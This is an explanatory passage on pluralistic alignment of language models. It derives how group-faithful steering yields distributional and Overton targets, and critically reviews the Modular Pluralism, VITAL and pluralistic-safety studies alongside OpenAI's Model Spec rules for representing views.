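If developers can steer a model faithfully to every group, they can in principle use it to meet the other two targets. Suppose everyone in a population belongs to exactly one group. Let w_g be group g's share of the population, P_H the human shares and P_M the model's probabilities.

1. The model is faithful to each group, so P_M(y | x, g) = P_H(y | x, g).
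2. Multiply both sides by w_g and add up over the groups: Σ w_g P_M(y | x, g) = Σ w_g P_H(y | x, g).
3. The right-hand side is P_H(y | x), the share of the whole population that gives answer y, so the mixture meets the distributional target.

If country A has 80 per cent of the combined population and country B 20 per cent, the mixture is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A developer could use this mixture by picking a group at random, with probability proportional to its size, and having the model answer as that group.

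For the Overton target, the developer takes the union of the groups' views and ignores the weights, which preserves the views of small groups. Suppose a group is 1 per cent of the population and 60 per cent of its members hold a view that nobody else holds. That view has a share of 0.6 per cent in the mixture, so a sample of 100 answers would miss it 55 per cent of the time, while the union always contains it. The union only approximates the Overton target, because it leaves out views that have good arguments but no supporters and includes harmful views that a safety limit would remove.

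The derivation fails if "faithful" means giving each group's most common answer. With countries of equal size, the mixture is then half "acceptable" and half "wrong", which is a TV of 0.3 from the real pooled shares. The union also omits "only as a last resort", as majority labels do. Caricature also distorts the mixture. The caricaturing model in the previous section gave 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for country A and the reverse for country B, so its mixture would be 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, which is a TV of 0.2 from the real pooled shares.

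### Missing, overlapping and split groups

Suppose a religious community makes up a fifth of the population, and its members split 0, 0.1 and 0.9 across three possible answers. Everyone else splits 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The shares for the whole population are then 0.28, 0.26 and 0.46, so a developer who leaves the community out is off by a total variation distance (TV) of 0.11. In general, the error is the missing group's share of the population multiplied by its TV from everyone else, so leaving out a small group barely affects the distributional target. But under the Overton target, leaving out even a small group removes any view that only its members hold from the union of views.

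Wu and Bodhwani warn that the mixture formula doesn't work for overlapping groups. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 70 are religious, 60 are over 65, and 30 are both. Only those 30 think the care-home move is wrong. If a developer treats religious people and older people as two groups and weights them by size, the mixture counts those 30 people twice. The estimated share who think the move is wrong is then 60 out of 130, or 46 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

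The developer can fix this by using three separate groups (religious only, older only, and both), as long as the survey reached enough people in each.

Some developers may prefer to give every group the same weight, so that large groups don't dominate. The result then depends on how the developer divides people into groups. With equal weights for countries A and B, "wrong" gets 35 per cent. If the developer splits country B into two regions whose people hold identical views, country B makes up two of the three groups and "wrong" rises to 43 per cent. With four such regions, it rises to 50 per cent. Population weights don't have this problem, because the parts of country B share its original weight.

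If the union includes every view that reaches 15 per cent in at least one group, splitting the groups can also add views to it but never remove them, because a view that reaches 15 per cent in a whole group must reach it in at least one part. A developer who wants a wider range of views therefore has a reason to divide the population finely, but one who estimates shares has a reason not to.

### One system for all three targets

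*Modular Pluralism* describes an early attempt to build a system along these lines. It combines a large main model with six small "community" models. The researchers made the community models by training copies of Mistral 7B on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each community model comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments differently for each target:

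- **Overton:** it summarises all the comments in one reply.
- **Steerable:** it selects the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and bases its reply on that.
- **Distributional:** it reads each comment separately, gives answer probabilities after each one, and software averages them using the communities' population shares.

The third procedure resembles the derivation, but it leaves out most of the disagreement within each community. A community that splits 60 to 40 is still represented by a single comment, so the output can reflect the split only if the main model still gives both views some probability when it is given that comment.

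The researchers compared the system with the main model alone, a prompt asking for diverse views, and a version that consulted only the most suitable community model. The table shows the best alternative and the best result from the full system, whether the main model was a base or a post-trained version:

| Test | Main model | Best alternative | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable: does a value support or oppose an act, or could it do either? | Llama 2 13B | 37.7% | 52.2% |
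| | ChatGPT | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Steerable: an American group's most common survey answer | Llama 2 13B | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Distributional: Jensen–Shannon distance from national opinion | Llama 2 13B | 0.295 | 0.274 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.335 | 0.274 |

(The first four rows show accuracy, where higher is better. In the last two, lower is better.)

For the Overton target, the system covered only about 15 per cent of the listed values with Llama 2 13B and 29 per cent with ChatGPT. In relative terms, this was 27.8 per cent more than the best alternative with Llama and 50.3 per cent more with ChatGPT. Coverage was low partly because only about half of the comments appeared anywhere in the main model's final reply.

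The researchers also report better results on MoralChoice, but these are weak evidence that a model matches a population. The researchers scored the ambiguous dilemmas against an assumed 50–50 split rather than survey data, so a model could do well by being unsure wherever they expected uncertainty.

The national results illustrate the missing-group problem. The community models learned mostly from American sources, and the improvement was largest for the United States (25.8 per cent) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3 per cent). With the base version of Llama 2 13B, the system was further from Nigerian opinion (0.296) than the model alone (0.274). Adding a community model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 per cent, and adding an Asian community model reduced it for Japan and India by 5.2 per cent. A developer can therefore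 add a missing group without retraining the main model, although a whole continent is a very coarse group.

### The same system on health questions

A later test was much less favourable. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, assembled 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions about health, with separate parts for the three targets. One Overton item is refusing vaccination, for which a good reply should cover health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. These are the percentages of listed values that eight post-trained models covered:

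| Main model | On its own | Prompt asking for diverse views | *Modular Pluralism* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 |

A one-line prompt beat the six community models every time. The models on their own also did better than the full system in seven of the eight cases. (The paper's text claims this for all eight, and for the base versions too, but its own results include exceptions.)

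Length may explain most of the gap. The software checks whether each sentence implies one of the listed values, so a longer reply has more chances to match one. Prompted replies averaged about 13 sentences across the eight models, and the full system's averaged 8.5. Coverage per sentence was therefore 2.3 percentage points for prompting and 2.4 for the full system. This comparison somewhat favours shorter replies, since the first few sentences probably cover the most obvious values.

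Shetty and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare pairs of replies to 100 questions. Prompting again did best against the full system with both human and GPT-4 judges, though people chose the full system's reply more often than GPT-4 did. Length is therefore unlikely to fully explain the results.

The summary step looks like the weakest part of the system. The six community comments covered about 48 per cent of the listed values, but no post-trained main model included more than about 25 per cent in its final reply. When the researchers replaced the community models with ten ordinary models playing health-related roles, the comments' coverage was almost the same, at 49 per cent. Combining several groups' views was harder in practice than in principle, because about half the values the comments covered were lost when a model turned them into readable prose.

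On the steerable questions, the models alone and the prompted models always took the top two places. The full system did relatively better on the distributional questions and sometimes came first, but base models alone were generally closest to the survey shares.

Shetty and colleagues suggest that ordinary models have improved enough for a simple prompt to work well. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 2 13B appears in both studies and its weights haven't changed. The studies also use different questions, and communities defined by American politics may be a poor fit for questions about health. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026) present later methods that also use VITAL and check coverage with the same kind of entailment software. A gain in coverage is therefore hard to trust without comparing the lengths of the replies.

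### Does including more people make a model less safe?

A developer may worry that a model trained to respect more views will also produce more harmful text. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested something close to this. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, on scales that included toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement between raters:

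| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that using every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using only the majority's rating. They conclude that including more views made the models safer.

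The result is encouraging but doesn't quite show that preserving disagreement caused the improvement, because averaging also replaces several ratings with one and did nearly as well as keeping them all. Majority voting may mainly lose information about how strongly people object. The last method may also have had a smaller effect because it had far less training data, as raters differed in about 85 per cent of cases.

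Only GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for safety, but people also disagree about what counts as toxic. Men in the study rated the same replies as less toxic than women did. The test therefore can't show whether the trained models satisfied more people, and it didn't evaluate any of the three targets.

Ali and colleagues found a trade-off between toxicity and emotional awareness. Training on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, but training on both lowered it by only 0.159. The combined training brought no significant extra gain in emotional awareness.

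The choice of raters mattered less than how their ratings were combined. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's, while the gap between using every rating and using only the majority's was 0.084. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from keeping all the ratings than from choosing between groups of raters, at least on these prompts.

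### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its public Model Spec, which it most recently updated on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The document is partly a goal, and OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it isn't a claim that the models already behave this way perfectly.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from the early 2025 version that correspond roughly to two of the targets, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". On the care-home question, the first rule would presumably lead a model to describe the three views without choosing one, which is close to the Overton target. The second allows something like steering, since a user could ask for the best case against the move. Verdicts drawn at random would fit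 badly with the first rule, even if they matched the population closely.

Both are user-level rules. In September 2025, OpenAI set the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline, and said that nobody can override the root rules in any conversation. A developer is a business that builds a product on the model, so if a care company in country B told the model to follow local expectations, its instruction would outrank that of a customer who disagreed with them. The order does not determine whose values the company ought to choose.

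Some of OpenAI's other principles limit which views a model may adopt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. Mowshowitz's list also includes rules on upholding fairness and avoiding hateful content about protected groups. A request to argue that landlords may turn away Roma tenants could conflict with these principles, even where most people approve of this. The August 2026 update also clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters in cases like the vaccine example, where a moral view depends partly on a false claim.

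### Choosing a target for the job

Besides keeping the distributional target mainly for research, Sorensen and colleagues suggest the Overton target for advice and the steerable target for customised work such as writing assistance. The care-home question shows what a developer would need in three such cases:

| Use | Main target | Whose judgements count | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council tests survey questions before asking residents | Distributional | The council's residents | Distance from the answers of each group of residents |
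| A daughter asks whether to move her father | Overton | People with a stake in such decisions, including frail parents | Whether people who hold each view feel represented |
| A hospital in country B drafts guidance for families | Steerable | The families it serves, within the law | Whether those families recognise their views and reasons |

The council should weight groups by their share of residents, not equally, and should look for groups that its earlier surveys missed. Stated percentages are enough for a forecast, but the council needs sampled answers to study how simulated residents respond to a series of related questions.

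One target may not be enough for the daughter, but the model can use more than one over the course of a conversation. It could first outline the three views and ask about her circumstances. If she then wants the strongest argument against the move, the model can switch to arguing that view and tell her it is doing so. A test that scores only the first reply would not measure this switch.

The hospital is the hardest case because "local" can mean its country, its patients or its legal duties. Suppose three in ten of the families it serves come from country A and have kept the views common there. Mixing the two countries' shares in those proportions gives 25 per cent for "acceptable", 30 per cent for "only as a last resort" and 45 per cent for "wrong". A model steered to country B's national survey would put "wrong" at 60 per cent and misrepresent many of the hospital's families. Country B's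 law allows the move once a doctor certifies that the family can't cope. Since the law determines what the hospital may do but not what a family ought to want, the guidance should state the legal condition as a fact and leave room for all three views.
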